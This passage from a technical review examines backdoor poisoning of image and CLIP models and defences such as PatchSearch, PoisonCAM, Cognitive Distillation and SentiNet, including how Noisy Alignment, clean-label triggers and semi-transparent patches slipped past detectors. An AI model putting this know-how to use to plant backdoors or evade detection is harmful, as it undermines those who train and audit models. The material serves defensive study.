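where m_j is a grid with 1 inside the blacked-out window and 0 elsewhere. A pixel scores high if hiding it tends to disturb the picture's cluster. PoisonCAM cuts out the window with the largest total and pastes it onto 1,000 hosts.

PoisonCAM's poison score differs slightly from PatchSearch's because it counts every host that changes cluster, whatever the new cluster is. This makes it a looser measure of transfer, since a patch that scattered hosts across fifty clusters would score high in PoisonCAM and low in PatchSearch.

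Qian and colleagues reran PatchSearch from its official code, on networks they had trained themselves. For MoCo-v3 with ViT-B on ImageNet-100, the two papers give these averages over ten targets:

| Poisoned pictures | Method | Pictures deleted | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, original | 1,567 | 98.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, rerun | 12,808 | 84.4% | 5.4% |
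| 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 1,571 | 98.7% | 49.3% |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, original | 2,368 | 99.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, rerun | 10,741 | 99.0% | 20.9% |
| 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 2,215 | 99.1% | 64.3% |

PoisonCAM did far better than the rerun of PatchSearch, but at the lower poisoning rate it only matched the PatchSearch results that Tejankar and colleagues had reported. The original and rerun results differ most for the rottweiler target, where all of the original top 20 pictures were poisoned but only two of the rerun's were. Qian and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could come from small differences in training or in the heat-map code. The large improvement they claim depends on which PatchSearch results are the baseline.

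Within the rerun, however, the evidence suggests that the main problem was locating the region. The example heat maps from Grad-CAM spread over irrelevant parts of the pictures, while the masking maps were concentrated on the trigger. PoisonCAM then pasted its cut-outs in much the same way, and 95% of its 20 top-ranked pictures for the rottweiler target were poisoned. Better cut-outs would not have helped if triggers had not transferred in these networks. A cleaner experiment would have changed only the map and kept the scoring rule the same.

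The rerun also shows how much the final classifier can compensate for a poor top 20. For the rottweiler target, only two of PatchSearch's top 20 pictures were poisoned, but it still reduced the attack success rate from 63.9% to 0.4%. It did less well on two other targets, leaving rates of 24.5% for "laptop" and 15.1% for "pirate ship", compared with 2.4% and 0.2% for PoisonCAM.

### Attacks that hide the trigger beside a real object

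Other groups have used PatchSearch to test new attacks, with very different results. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) studies attackers who have no labels either and must choose which pictures to poison by a method such as clustering. PatchSearch cut the success rates of the paper's two attacks to about 2.4%, compared with 1.7% for an attacker who knew the labels.

It did much worse against *Noisy Alignment*, an attack from *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025). The attacker makes an image by placing a clean picture of the target category beside another picture with the trigger in its centre. Many self-supervised methods train a network to give similar representations to two random crops of the same image. When one crop contains the trigger and the other contains the target object, the network learns to treat the trigger and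 the object as alike.

Against this attack, PatchSearch deleted 38,710 pictures from the data for a MoCo-v2 network, roughly 30% of the training set, and caught 46.3% of the poisoned pictures. For a network trained with SimSiam, it deleted 28,666 pictures, roughly 23% of the set, and caught 49.1% of the poisoned ones. Only about 1% of the deleted pictures were poisoned. Deleting the same number of pictures at random would have caught about 30% and 23% of the poisoned ones, so the search did only moderately better than chance. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time on the MoCo-v2 network and 77.1% on the SimSiam network.

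A weak backdoor can't explain this failure, because without a defence the trigger succeeded on 84.8% of pictures for MoCo-v2 and 97.1% for SimSiam. A more likely explanation is that Grad-CAM's heat map highlighted the real object of the target category, which takes up half of each poisoned image, instead of the trigger. The clustering could also have failed by spreading the poisoned images over many clusters. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* reports only the final detection figures, which don't show which step went wrong.

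PatchSearch did similarly poorly against *CorruptEncoder* (2022), an earlier attack that also combines a reference picture and a trigger in one image, finding only 37.1% of the poisoned pictures. This result isn't broken down by step either, but the two results together suggest that PatchSearch depends on the trigger being the most conspicuous reason for a picture's place in its cluster. Tejankar and colleagues warn that their method assumes a patch-shaped trigger smaller than the objects of interest.

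### Searching training data without pasting

Masking alone can also serve as the test. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) learns a mask for each picture that keeps as little of it as possible while preserving the network's output. Backdoored pictures get unusually small masks because the trigger alone is enough to sustain the output. The detector adds up each mask's values and flags pictures whose total falls well below the average or median. This method needs no host images or fixed window size, but it does not check whether the remaining pixels would override the content of a different picture. A clean photograph whose class depends on one small detail could also get a small mask.

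Much of the newer work doesn't use patches. *DEFUSE* (2026) describes some detectors that treat clusters as substitute labels and apply methods from supervised learning, and others that look for outliers among the representations. Gupta and Passerone train conventional classifiers on features from ImageBind, a pretrained model, to recognise poisoned pictures before anyone trains a new network on them. This avoids the slowest part of PatchSearch, a full training run on data that may be poisoned, which took about 16 hours for the transformer, compared with an hour and a half for the search itself.

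## Why a trigger overrides the rest of the image and most natural regions do not

A region pasted onto a host image changes the classifier's answer only if it supports its own class more strongly than the rest of the image supports another. Poisoning with false labels trains the network to follow the trigger even when the rest of the image indicates a different class. Ordinary training does not do this for a cat's ear, which only has to help identify the cat in pictures that contain the rest of it.

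### A simple additive model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers, and real networks follow it only roughly. Suppose that each part of a picture adds a fixed amount to the raw score of each class, whatever else the picture contains. Let m be the lead of the host image's own class over the target class, and let s be the amount that the pasted region adds to the target class's score. Leaving aside third classes and whatever the region covers up, the network switches to the target class when

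s > m

The transfer rate of the region is then the share of host images whose m is below s.

Suppose a pair of cat ears adds 2 to a classifier's score for "cat". In a photograph of a cat, the fur and body add another 5, and the total of 7 beats the score of every other class. Pasting the ears onto a photograph of a car in which "car" leads "cat" by 7 reduces the lead to 5, so the classifier still answers "car". The ears add as much as before, but the fur and body are missing and the rest of the image favors "car".

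An attacker puts a red square on photographs of cars like this one and relabels them "cat". The network gets these pictures wrong until the square adds more than 7. Training doesn't stop there, either. With only two classes in play, softmax gives the target class the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m − s))

which is just 50% when s equals m. Training reduces a loss of −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. To reach 99% on a car with a lead of 7, the square must add about 11.6, and that leaves it a good deal of strength to spare on other hosts.

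Host images differ in how firmly the network classifies them. If the leads of 1,000 hosts were normally distributed around 7 with a standard deviation of 2, regions of different strengths would do this:

| Score the region adds (s) | Hosts that switch, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 (the ears) | 6 |
| 5 | 159 |
| 7 | 500 |
| 9 | 841 |
| 11.6 (the trained trigger) | 989 |

The ears and the trigger are at the flat ends of this curve, where a small change in strength has little effect on the transfer rate. The curve is steep in the middle, so a region that is somewhat stronger than another can have several times its transfer rate.

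Ordinary training probably also limits how much natural regions influence the prediction. A street photograph labelled "car" may have a cat on the pavement, and training on it teaches the network that a small cat should not determine the label. In a simple backdoor attack, the trigger appears only under the target label, so nothing in the data teaches the network to discount it.

### Do the parts of a picture really add up?

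Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that nearly satisfy the additive model by design. Their BagNets compute class scores separately for every small patch of a picture and then average them, ignoring the patches' positions. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with patches of 17 × 17 pixels. The lower figure is about the same as that of AlexNet, an earlier network that processes the whole picture. Adding up local evidence is therefore enough to classify ImageNet pictures fairly well.

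Averaging also lets us calculate how concentrated a trigger's evidence has to be. Suppose a region supplies 5% of the patches and the host's lead is spread evenly over the other 95%. The image is classified as the target class only if the region's patches favour that class, on average, more than 19 times as strongly as the host's patches favour their own. A trigger is a single strong feature, but the evidence for a cat is normally spread over its ears, eyes, legs and fur, so no one part needs to be nearly that strong. Brendel and Bethge suspect that ordinary networks also rely on "a large number of relatively weak and local statistical regularities".

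Some natural patches do carry a lot of evidence for a class, sometimes without showing the object itself. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up. They identified book jackets mainly from lettering. They also classified a photograph of a miniskirt as "book jacket" because of the letters in it, and a photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like those of a green apple. VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, misclassified the same two photographs.

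To test additivity in ordinary networks, Brendel and Bethge blanked out patches one at a time and then all together, replacing each with its average colour. If the parts contribute independently, the two procedures should agree:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)]

Here ℓ is the raw score of the class, x is the picture, and δ_i is the change that blanks out patch i. The left side is the drop in score when all the patches are blanked out at once, and the right side is the sum of the drops when each is blanked out alone. The two sides are equal for a BagNet if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they correlated closely for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but the correlation was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks.

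Brendel and Bethge resynthesised images so that local textures survived but the overall layout did not. This reduced VGG-16's accuracy only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the resulting images very hard to recognise.

Newer networks fit the model less well. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same pieces, arranged to show a different object in each. Adding up the pieces gives the same total for both pictures, and BagNets scored near chance, as expected. Some recent models could tell the two pictures apart, apparently by combining information from distant parts of the image. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local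 shape. This reliance was substantially lower with modern training methods, and in vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design.

The additive model therefore fits older convolutional networks best, and most of the evidence on pasting comes from these networks. In a network that depends on arrangement, a detached pair of ears should lose even more of its effect, because part of that effect came from being on a cat's head. A trigger need not lose any, because the attacker can stamp it on training images with varied surroundings.

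### Triggers with and without false labels

If false labels are what make a trigger strong, then a trigger that appears only on correctly labelled pictures should be weaker. In training, each picture pushes up the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. For the relabelled car, p is about 0.1%. For a cat photograph with a red square on it and a lead of 7 for "cat", p is about 99.9%, which makes the push roughly 1,100 times smaller. Once the network can recognise cats, it learns almost nothing about the square from such pictures. It can still learn the square earlier in training, when a square that always looks the same may be an easier clue than a cat.

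*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives much the same explanation for why clean-label attacks, which leave every label correct, are difficult. The network can classify the poisoned pictures from the usual features of their class and ignore the trigger. Some attackers use stronger trigger patterns, and others suppress the class's own features in the poisoned pictures so that the network has to use the trigger. With one of the surveyed approaches, the network came to require the trigger and misclassified clean pictures of the target class.

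*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) allows a direct comparison of relabelled and clean-label attacks. The researchers trained CLIP models on about 2.3 million captioned pictures from the web, using a 16 × 16 patch of black and white pixels as the trigger and "banana" as the target. In the relabelled version, the attacker replaces the captions of poisoned pictures with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the patch only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas. The table compares these results with those of Tejankar and colleagues, whose attacker also stamps the trigger only on pictures that really belong to the target category.

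| Network and training | Pictures that carried the trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Relabelled | 0.01% | 100% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | Target class only | 0.07% | 95.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Relabelled | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Target class only | 0.07% | 19.0% |
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-18 | Target class only | 0.5% | 14.2% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | Target class only | 0.5% | 34.5% |
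| BYOL, ResNet-18 | Target class only | 0.5% | 42.0% |
| MoCo-v3, ViT-B | Target class only | 1.0% | 51.2% |

The two CLIP transformers are the strongest evidence for the explanation. They had similar numbers of poisoned pictures, roughly 2,300 and 1,600, but the relabelled trigger worked on nearly all the test pictures and the clean-label trigger on about a fifth. With ResNet-50, the clean-label trigger worked almost as well as the relabelled one, but it needed seven times as many poisoned pictures, about 1,600 instead of 230.

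Relabelling also changed the wording of the captions. Huang and colleagues tested their models by comparing each picture with standard phrases such as "a photo of a banana". The false captions used such phrases, while the genuine captions that mentioned bananas varied in their wording. This gave the relabelled trigger an advantage unrelated to overriding other evidence. The experiment used only one target, and the reported computing time implies one trained network per result.

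The self-supervised results are a weaker test because they have no relabelled counterpart. They differ from the CLIP results in training method, dataset and trigger. These attacks did worse than the CLIP attacks even though their triggers had about ten times as many pixels and their poisoning rate was higher. Their success rates also varied widely. With BYOL, the trigger succeeded on 69% of pictures when the target was "goose" and 18% when it was "ambulance". Under the additive model, triggers of middling strength would vary like this because they fall on the steep part of the curve. But each target had its own trigger pattern, which may explain some of the variation.

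Some clean-label triggers are strong, so false labels can't be the whole explanation. The one in the CLIP ResNet-50 is an example. In Tejankar and colleagues' food experiment, the trigger worked on 62.5% of pictures on average and on 86% when the target was devilled eggs. The Noisy Alignment attack reached 97% on one network by getting it to match crops of the trigger with crops of the target object. A trigger's strength probably depends on whether training ever requires it to stand in for the target class by itself, and a false label is an easy and reliable way to require this.

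A trigger may also override the rest of the image more easily when the network is weak. The CLIP models classified only 15% to 17% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, so in many host images the correct class probably had only a small lead over the others. During training, relying on the trigger also reduces the loss more when the network barely recognises the banana.

### What happens when training includes pasted crops

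If a trigger works because a small region can determine the network's output, then training the network to prevent this should weaken the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with i-CutMix, which pastes a random crop of one training image onto another. The correct answer in the self-supervised task is then a blend of the two images, weighted by area, so a crop that covers a tenth of the image should account for a tenth of the answer.

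They also tried changing one part of the method at a time. These tests used a vision transformer, a 0.5% poisoning rate and "rottweiler" as the target. The middle column shows the number of errors the trigger caused on 4,950 pictures of other categories.

| What training pasted onto the pictures | Pictures wrongly assigned to "rottweiler" | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,412 | 70.5% |
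| Crops of other pictures, with blended answers | 268 | 75.6% |
| Crops of other pictures, with the original answer | 104 | 71.4% |
| Black boxes | 1,333 | 71.5% |
| Random noise | 1,480 | 70.5% |

Covering part of each training picture with black boxes or noise hardly changed the result, even though this sometimes hid the trigger. Crops from other pictures hide just as much, but they also add real content, so the network must learn to classify a picture despite competing evidence as well as missing evidence. The crops protected best when the picture kept its original label, which amounts to training the network to ignore a pasted region. Blending the two pictures' labels protected less but improved accuracy on clean pictures.

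i-CutMix also helped with targets other than rottweilers. Averaged over ten targets, it reduced the attack success rate to between one-seventh and one-fifth of its former value in each of the four self-supervised settings in the earlier table.

Tejankar and colleagues conclude that crops force the network to use the whole image instead of small patches. Another possible explanation is that the crops directly weaken the association between the trigger and rottweilers. Because 0.5% of the training pictures carry the trigger, about 0.5% of the random crops come from those pictures, and some of these crops will contain the trigger. Each pass through the data could therefore show the network hundreds of pictures with the trigger and no rottweiler. Taking crops only from clean pictures would distinguish between the two explanations.

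A second experiment supports the general explanation because it involved no triggers. Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch's pasting test on networks trained on clean data, using patches from clean training images and treating each patch's poison score as its potency. Training with i-CutMix reduced the total potency of these patches by 71.3% for a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL and by 45.4% for a vision transformer trained with MoCo-v3.

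The same change in training weakened both triggers and natural patches, so triggers are unlikely to work through an entirely separate mechanism. In these networks, both seem to rely on a general tendency to give small regions a lot of weight, which poisoning exploits for one chosen pattern. The gap between triggers and natural regions also depends on how the network was trained. Natural patches are more potent in a network trained without crops, so more harmless regions could be mistaken for triggers in a pasting test. We can't tell how large this problem is from the percentages, because they don't show how many natural patches transferred to begin with.

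### What the trigger changes inside the network

An attacker's success rate shows only that a trigger overrides the rest of the image. Several studies have examined how the backdoor changes the network to make this easy.

Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, searched for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that push a network towards a chosen class when added to almost any picture. The search needs a few hundred clean pictures and no knowledge of the trigger. In additive terms, it looks for the smallest change whose s exceeds the m of most hosts. For one backdoored ResNet-18, the pattern for the target class had a size of 4.49, measured as the sum of the absolute changes, while the patterns for the other classes averaged 53.76. The contrast held up over 50 CIFAR-10 networks of each kind:

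| Networks | Average size of the recovered pattern |
|---|---|
| Clean | 48.99 |
| Backdoored with a 2 × 2 trigger | 9.83 |
| Backdoored with a 3 × 3 trigger | 12.02 |

A single pattern can also change a clean network's predictions, but it has to be four or five times as large as in a backdoored network. Xu and colleagues describe the backdoor as a shortcut from every other class to the target class. Their results fit the idea that poisoning gives a small amount of image content an unusually strong effect. They also warn that a search for such a pattern can recover a real feature of the class, such as an aeroplane's wings, instead of the trigger.

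The last layer of a typical classifier gives the additive model a firmer basis. Earlier layers turn the picture x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer computes the class scores as

scores = W·φ(x) + b

where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants. If a trigger changes the features by d, it changes the scores by exactly W·d. At this stage the contributions really do add up, and the model fails only to the extent that d varies from one host to another.

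*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* estimates a common direction for d by averaging the features of pictures with and without the trigger and subtracting the clean average from the triggered one. Multiplying this direction by W gave a large positive number for the target class and small numbers for all the others. The trigger therefore acts mostly by raising the target's score, rather than by lowering the score of the class the host image shows.

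The paper then moves the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along the common direction without using the trigger. The network gave the target class an average probability of about 7% with no movement, about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved them, and close to 100% at the full distance. Results varied most between pictures around the halfway point, as expected if hosts with a small lead switch sooner than hosts with a large one. At the full distance, every picture had a high probability for the target class, so one shared shift was enough to override every host in the sample, although the sample was small and only one ten-class network was tested.

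Pixel patterns other than the trigger can produce the same shift. The paper's search method slightly adjusts a picture's pixels so that its features move along the backdoor direction and its score for the target class rises. This succeeded on between 63% and 100% of pictures, depending on the dataset, network and attack. The method rewards movement along the backdoor direction, which partly explains why the features move that way. Ordinary targeted attacks don't reward this movement, but the paper reports that they can also move features towards the same region. Each pattern was made for a single picture, so these results don't establish that a backdoored network has many different patches that would transfer.

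Untargeted attacks, by contrast, only had to make the network wrong, and the backdoor's target was among the classes they reached least often. This is compatible with the small universal perturbations that Xu and colleagues found, because the two searches solve different problems. An untargeted attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify one image, which usually moves that image into a neighbouring class. A universal perturbation has to work on images of every kind, and using the backdoor requires a much smaller change than any alternative.

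In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) observe that a triggered picture gets the target class's label but has a different internal representation from genuine pictures of that class. Their detector, Beatrix, records how strongly features occur together in clean pictures of each class and flags pictures that break the pattern. On triggers that vary from picture to picture, it achieved an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 91.1%, against 36.9% for the best earlier method. Beatrix could not do this if triggers just recreated the features of the target class. A cat's ear raises the score for "cat" through features that normally occur with fur, eyes and whiskers, but a trigger can raise it without any of these features.

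### Natural objects in the wrong scene

The additive model assumes that a region contributes the same amount wherever it is placed. For natural objects this often isn't true. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of photographs, pasted them into others and ran object detectors on the results. In their main example, an elephant pasted into a living room went undetected at many positions, and at one the detector labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also changed the detection of other objects. The detector missed a cup and a book in some versions, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

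In another example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, a detector labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". They then changed only the pixels around the cat, step by step. Blanking out everything outside the detection box made no difference, but blanking out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat changed the label to "cat". When they then put random noise outside the box, the label became "dog".

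To measure the effect on the host, they moved a pasted object across 29 images in steps of five pixels. By a fairly loose standard, the object disturbed detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions, mostly because it covered them. When they counted only positions where it touched none of the originals, the figure fell to 4.5%. The additive model's fixed m is therefore a reasonable approximation at most positions but a poor one at a few. Cut-out objects also have unnaturally sharp edges, which may account for some of the errors.

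Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer detectors and more careful blending. They replaced the backgrounds of 1,079 single-object photographs with natural scenes containing nothing that the detectors should report. Across five detectors, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. When they made an error on an object, the detectors usually missed it entirely rather than mislabelling it.

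These are relative increases, so they can sound worse than they are. A detector that went from missing 5% of objects to missing 15% would show a 200% increase but still find 85% of them. A more fitting background also didn't always help. Zlotnikov and colleagues scored each pairing by how often the object and that type of scene occur together, and the detectors did best on pairings with middling scores.

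Even so, this test was easier than getting a pasted region to change a classifier's answer. The detectors were given the entire object and could report it without rejecting anything else in the picture. A classifier gives one answer, so a fragment of the same object would have to outweigh the whole host image. If complete objects are harder to recognize when their surroundings change, it is not surprising that most fragments fail to transfer.

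Training can also reduce this dependence on context. Zlotnikov and colleagues trained detectors on pictures in which they had altered the relation between objects and backgrounds, and the detectors did better on both the original and the manipulated test pictures. This training rewards a detector for finding objects in unfamiliar places, whereas i-CutMix made natural patches less potent because it trains a network to give a pasted crop no more than its share of the prediction. How far a natural region transfers thus depends partly on how the network learned to treat content that doesn't belong to the scene.

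## How patch size changes the result

A region that covers 80% of a host image usually makes the model predict the region's class, whether or not anyone planted it. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) notes that, with clean images, replacing 80% of a picture with a sample of another class will very likely make the model predict that other class. At 100%, only the source image remains, and the model has already assigned it to class t, so every region has a transfer rate of 100% at full size. A transfer rate therefore means little unless we know how much of the host the region covered.

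### Added evidence and covering

A larger region adds more evidence for its own class and also hides more of the evidence for the host's class. Suppose that a photograph of a dog contains 7 points of evidence for "dog", and that a host image favours "horse" over "dog" by 7 points, with both amounts distributed evenly over the pictures. A piece of the dog photograph covering a fraction a of the host changes the answer to "dog" if

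7a > 7(1 − a)

which happens once a exceeds one half. The left side is the added evidence, and the right side is what covering leaves of the host's lead. If covering cost the host nothing, the right side would stay at 7 and the dog could not win at any size. If the region added nothing, the left side would be zero and "dog" could not win either, although the network might become unsure or drift to some third class.

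Noise of the same size tests covering by itself, but it matters what the defender counts. Here are three regions pasted onto 100 hosts, with invented figures:

| Region | Area covered | "Dog" with the region | "Dog" with noise | Host's own class with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 5% | 95 | 1 | 97 |
| Dog's ear | 5% | 3 | 1 | 97 |
| Most of a dog photograph | 65% | 92 | 3 | 20 |

Net transfer, the difference between the third and fourth columns, is 94 points for the trigger and 89 for the large piece of photograph. Subtracting the noise result changes little, because noise is rarely classified as a dog at any size. Only the last column distinguishes the two, by showing that with the large piece, most hosts lose their own class even without the dog. SentiNet uses average confidence under noise for a similar purpose.

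### Small triggers and added evidence

Very small triggers cover so little of the picture that they nearly isolate the effect of added evidence. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) planted square triggers whose sides were 4%, 6% or 8% of the picture's side, covering 0.16%, 0.36% or 0.64% of its area. They started from four standard pretrained networks, retrained only some of the layers on poisoned data, and repeated each experiment five times.

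Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size influences the attack more than the poisoning rate does, at least for the poisoning rates they tried, from 0.5% to 2%. Enlarging the side of a black square in the bottom-right corner from 6% to 8% raised the attack success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%, with 1% of the training pictures poisoned. With the square in the top-right corner, GoogLeNet's success rate rose from around 10% to more than 80% in one setting. On handwritten digits with a white square in the bottom-left corner, AlexNet's rate stayed near 10% for the two smaller sizes but reached as much as 80% for the largest.

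Hiding more of the image can't explain jumps like these, since even the largest square covers less than 1% of it. The networks probably learned the larger squares more easily. Most of the networks had frozen early layers, so they could only use a trigger that their existing features already picked up. Because the trigger size changed in both training and testing, these results show how well a network learns a trigger of a given size, not the effect of enlarging a trigger it has already learned.

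Covering more of each poisoned picture with the trigger doesn't always make the backdoor much stronger. Tejankar and colleagues pasted five copies of their trigger onto each poisoned picture instead of one, increasing the area covered from 5% to about 25%. The attack success rate rose only from 34.5% to 40.3%, and PatchSearch still cut it to 0.8%.

### The toaster patch and a picture of a toaster

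Brown and colleagues made the most direct comparison of an attack pattern with natural content at the same size. They used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control for their "toaster" patch. For each size, they placed the patch or the control at random positions on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures and counted how often the network classified the result as a toaster. With 400 pictures, sampling error is at most about five percentage points either way.

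Three kinds of optimised patch were tested. The first was optimised and tested on the same single network. The second was optimised on five networks together, and its success was averaged over all five. The third was optimised on four networks and tested on a fifth.

Brown and colleagues show their success rates as curves and give no percentages in the text, but the ordering is clear. At 10% of the image size, patches tested on the networks used to make them were already very successful, while the real toaster did far worse. In the SentiNet experiments of Chou and colleagues, the patch covered about a quarter of the picture and worked 84.5% of the time.

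Chou and colleagues point out that a large enough picture of a real toaster also makes the network output "toaster", which they say raises the question of what counts as an attack. A network that gives this label to a photograph mostly filled by a toaster has made no mistake. The patch is abnormal because it produces the same label while most of the host image is still visible.

Brown and colleagues varied the patch's scale while optimising it, which should have helped it work at many sizes. An attacker who poisons training data with a trigger of one fixed size doesn't expose the network to that variation. The experiment also included no planted triggers, so the comparison supports the claim about triggers only by analogy. It is better evidence about natural features, because a whole, recognisable object of the target class transferred poorly when it was small, even though it should carry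 more evidence than an ear or a patch of fur.

### When a patch is too large for SentiNet

As a patch grows, the network's confidence under noise falls, and the patch's position on SentiNet's plot moves closer to those of large harmless objects. Chou and colleagues measured this decline for adversarial patches of several sizes. They then made the patches partly transparent, as an attacker might to weaken them just enough to escape detection.

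This worked for patches with a size ratio above 0.35, which fell below SentiNet's decision boundary while still fooling the network 90% of the time. That limit is about a third of the picture if the ratio refers to area, but only about an eighth if it refers to side length. SentiNet had handled opaque patches covering a quarter of the picture well. The failure therefore came from size and transparency together, and the experiment doesn't establish that SentiNet misses every patch above a certain size.

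Chou and colleagues accept that their method has difficulty with very large objects and say it is meant to catch small, unnoticeable attacks. This limit is reasonable for a sticker in a street, but it matters more in automated systems where nobody looks at the images, because an attacker there gains little by keeping a patch small.

### Searching without knowing the trigger's size

A defender searching training data for a trigger must choose a window size without knowing the trigger's size. Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch with windows from 10 to 200 pixels wide on a trigger 50 pixels wide. The share of poisoned images among the 20 top-ranked was highest for windows close to 50 pixels wide.

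On a picture 224 pixels wide, a 10-pixel window covers 0.2% of the area and can hold only 4% of the trigger. A 200-pixel window covers 80% of the area, which is almost the limiting case, so a patch from nearly any picture should move a host into that picture's cluster. Poisoned and clean pictures score alike at both sizes, low with the 10-pixel window and high with the 200-pixel one.

This suggests a way to choose the window without knowing the trigger. For each width, the defender computes the relative standard deviation of the poison scores:

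RSD = standard deviation ÷ mean

and keeps the width with the highest value. In an invented example with 1,000 hosts, suppose that at 50 pixels 95% of the patches score 10 and 5% score 800. The mean is 49.5, the standard deviation is 172 and the RSD is 3.5. At 120 pixels, the scores might average 400 with a standard deviation of 200. The absolute spread is now larger, but the RSD is only 0.5, because nearly every patch moves a lot of hosts. Dividing by the mean prevents the general rise in scores from passing for a distinction between pictures.

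In every setting that Tejankar and colleagues plotted, the width with the highest RSD also gave the best top 20. Choosing the width by RSD could fail with very small windows, however. If one patch in 1,000 moved a single host and the rest moved none, the RSD would be about 32, although the scores would contain almost no information. A defender could avoid this by ignoring widths at which hardly any patches move a host. A clean dataset would also have a width with the highest RSD, so this method can help find an existing trigger but can't establish whether there is one.

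Size causes a different problem for scanners that examine a finished model. They have no suspicious picture to cut up, so they search for a pattern, up to some maximum size, that would make the model classify images of one class as another. Liu and colleagues studied the second round of TrojAI, a competition in which IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, asks entrants to identify the backdoored models in a large collection. The models classified synthetic traffic signs placed on street scenes. In 276 of them, the trigger was a polygon stamped on the sign, covering between 85 and 3,200 pixels.

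A scanner that stops at 400 pixels may miss the larger polygons. But when Liu and colleagues raised the limit from 400 to 3,200 pixels for a scanner called ABS, its false alarms rose to more than 400 of the 552 clean models. Even if it had caught all 276 models with polygons, at most about 41% of its alarms across these two groups would have been correct. A 3,200-pixel patch covers 6.4% of a 224 × 224 picture, far below the 80% case.

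Optimisation explains part of the difference. ABS adjusts its pattern until it works, whereas a pasting test uses only what a photograph already contains. ABS also only has to move images from one class into one other class, which is easier than moving host images of every kind. In one clean model, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and ABS produced a pattern resembling the target's symbol. A small patch can contain everything that distinguishes two such classes. Lowering the size limit reduces these false alarms but can't eliminate them, because some natural triggers are very small.

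### The smallest region that is enough

Another approach is to measure size directly. Cognitive Distillation, the masking method from *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, assumes that a backdoored picture needs unusually little of its content to keep its label. For each picture x, it looks for the mask m that minimises

‖f(x) − f(m·x + (1 − m)·δ)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m)

f is the network's output, either its raw class scores or its internal features. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and δ is a random colour that fills the parts the mask removes. The first term penalises changes in the output. The second penalises the total of the mask's values, and TV keeps the mask smooth by penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring mask values. α and β set the balance between the three terms. The method draws a new δ at every step because a fixed black filling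 would let it remove black pixels without changing the output, even when they were part of the trigger.

To check incoming pictures, the defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the mask totals on a few trusted clean pictures, and flags anything below

t = μ − γσ

where γ controls the sensitivity. The experiments set γ to 1, which would flag about 16% of clean pictures if their totals followed a normal distribution.

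The version of Cognitive Distillation based on class scores ranked pictures well, with an average AUROC of 96.5% on training pictures and 94.9% on test pictures across twelve attacks, three datasets and six convolutional networks. STRIP averaged 78.6% and 76.0%. However, STRIP did slightly better on the training set for small pictures with an ordinary patch trigger, with 97.9% against 94.0%. Cognitive Distillation's advantage came largely from triggers that filter, warp or tint the whole picture.

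Those triggers seem to contradict the assumption, since they cover 100% of the image. To test whether the networks needed the whole trigger, *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* used the masks to restrict it to about 40% of each poisoned training picture and restored the original pixels elsewhere. Networks trained on these pictures still responded to the full triggers about as often as before, and slightly more often for three of the attacks. But 40% of a picture is not a small region. The masks count as small because their size is the sum of their values, most of which are low. A pixel kept at a strength of 0.1, for example, adds only 0.1 to the total. A mask like that doesn't give a defender a compact piece to cut out and paste.

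The region is also set against a flat colour, so it doesn't have to outweigh the features of another photograph, and clean pictures with one easy clue can get small masks too. In a dataset of celebrity portraits, those with the smallest masks for a gender classifier unusually often showed blond hair and heavy make-up, a known bias of that dataset.

### A score that points the wrong way

Huang and colleagues tested Cognitive Distillation on much larger training sets in their study of poisoned CLIP models. Their patch trigger covers about 0.5% of an image 224 pixels wide. AUC in the table means the same as AUROC.

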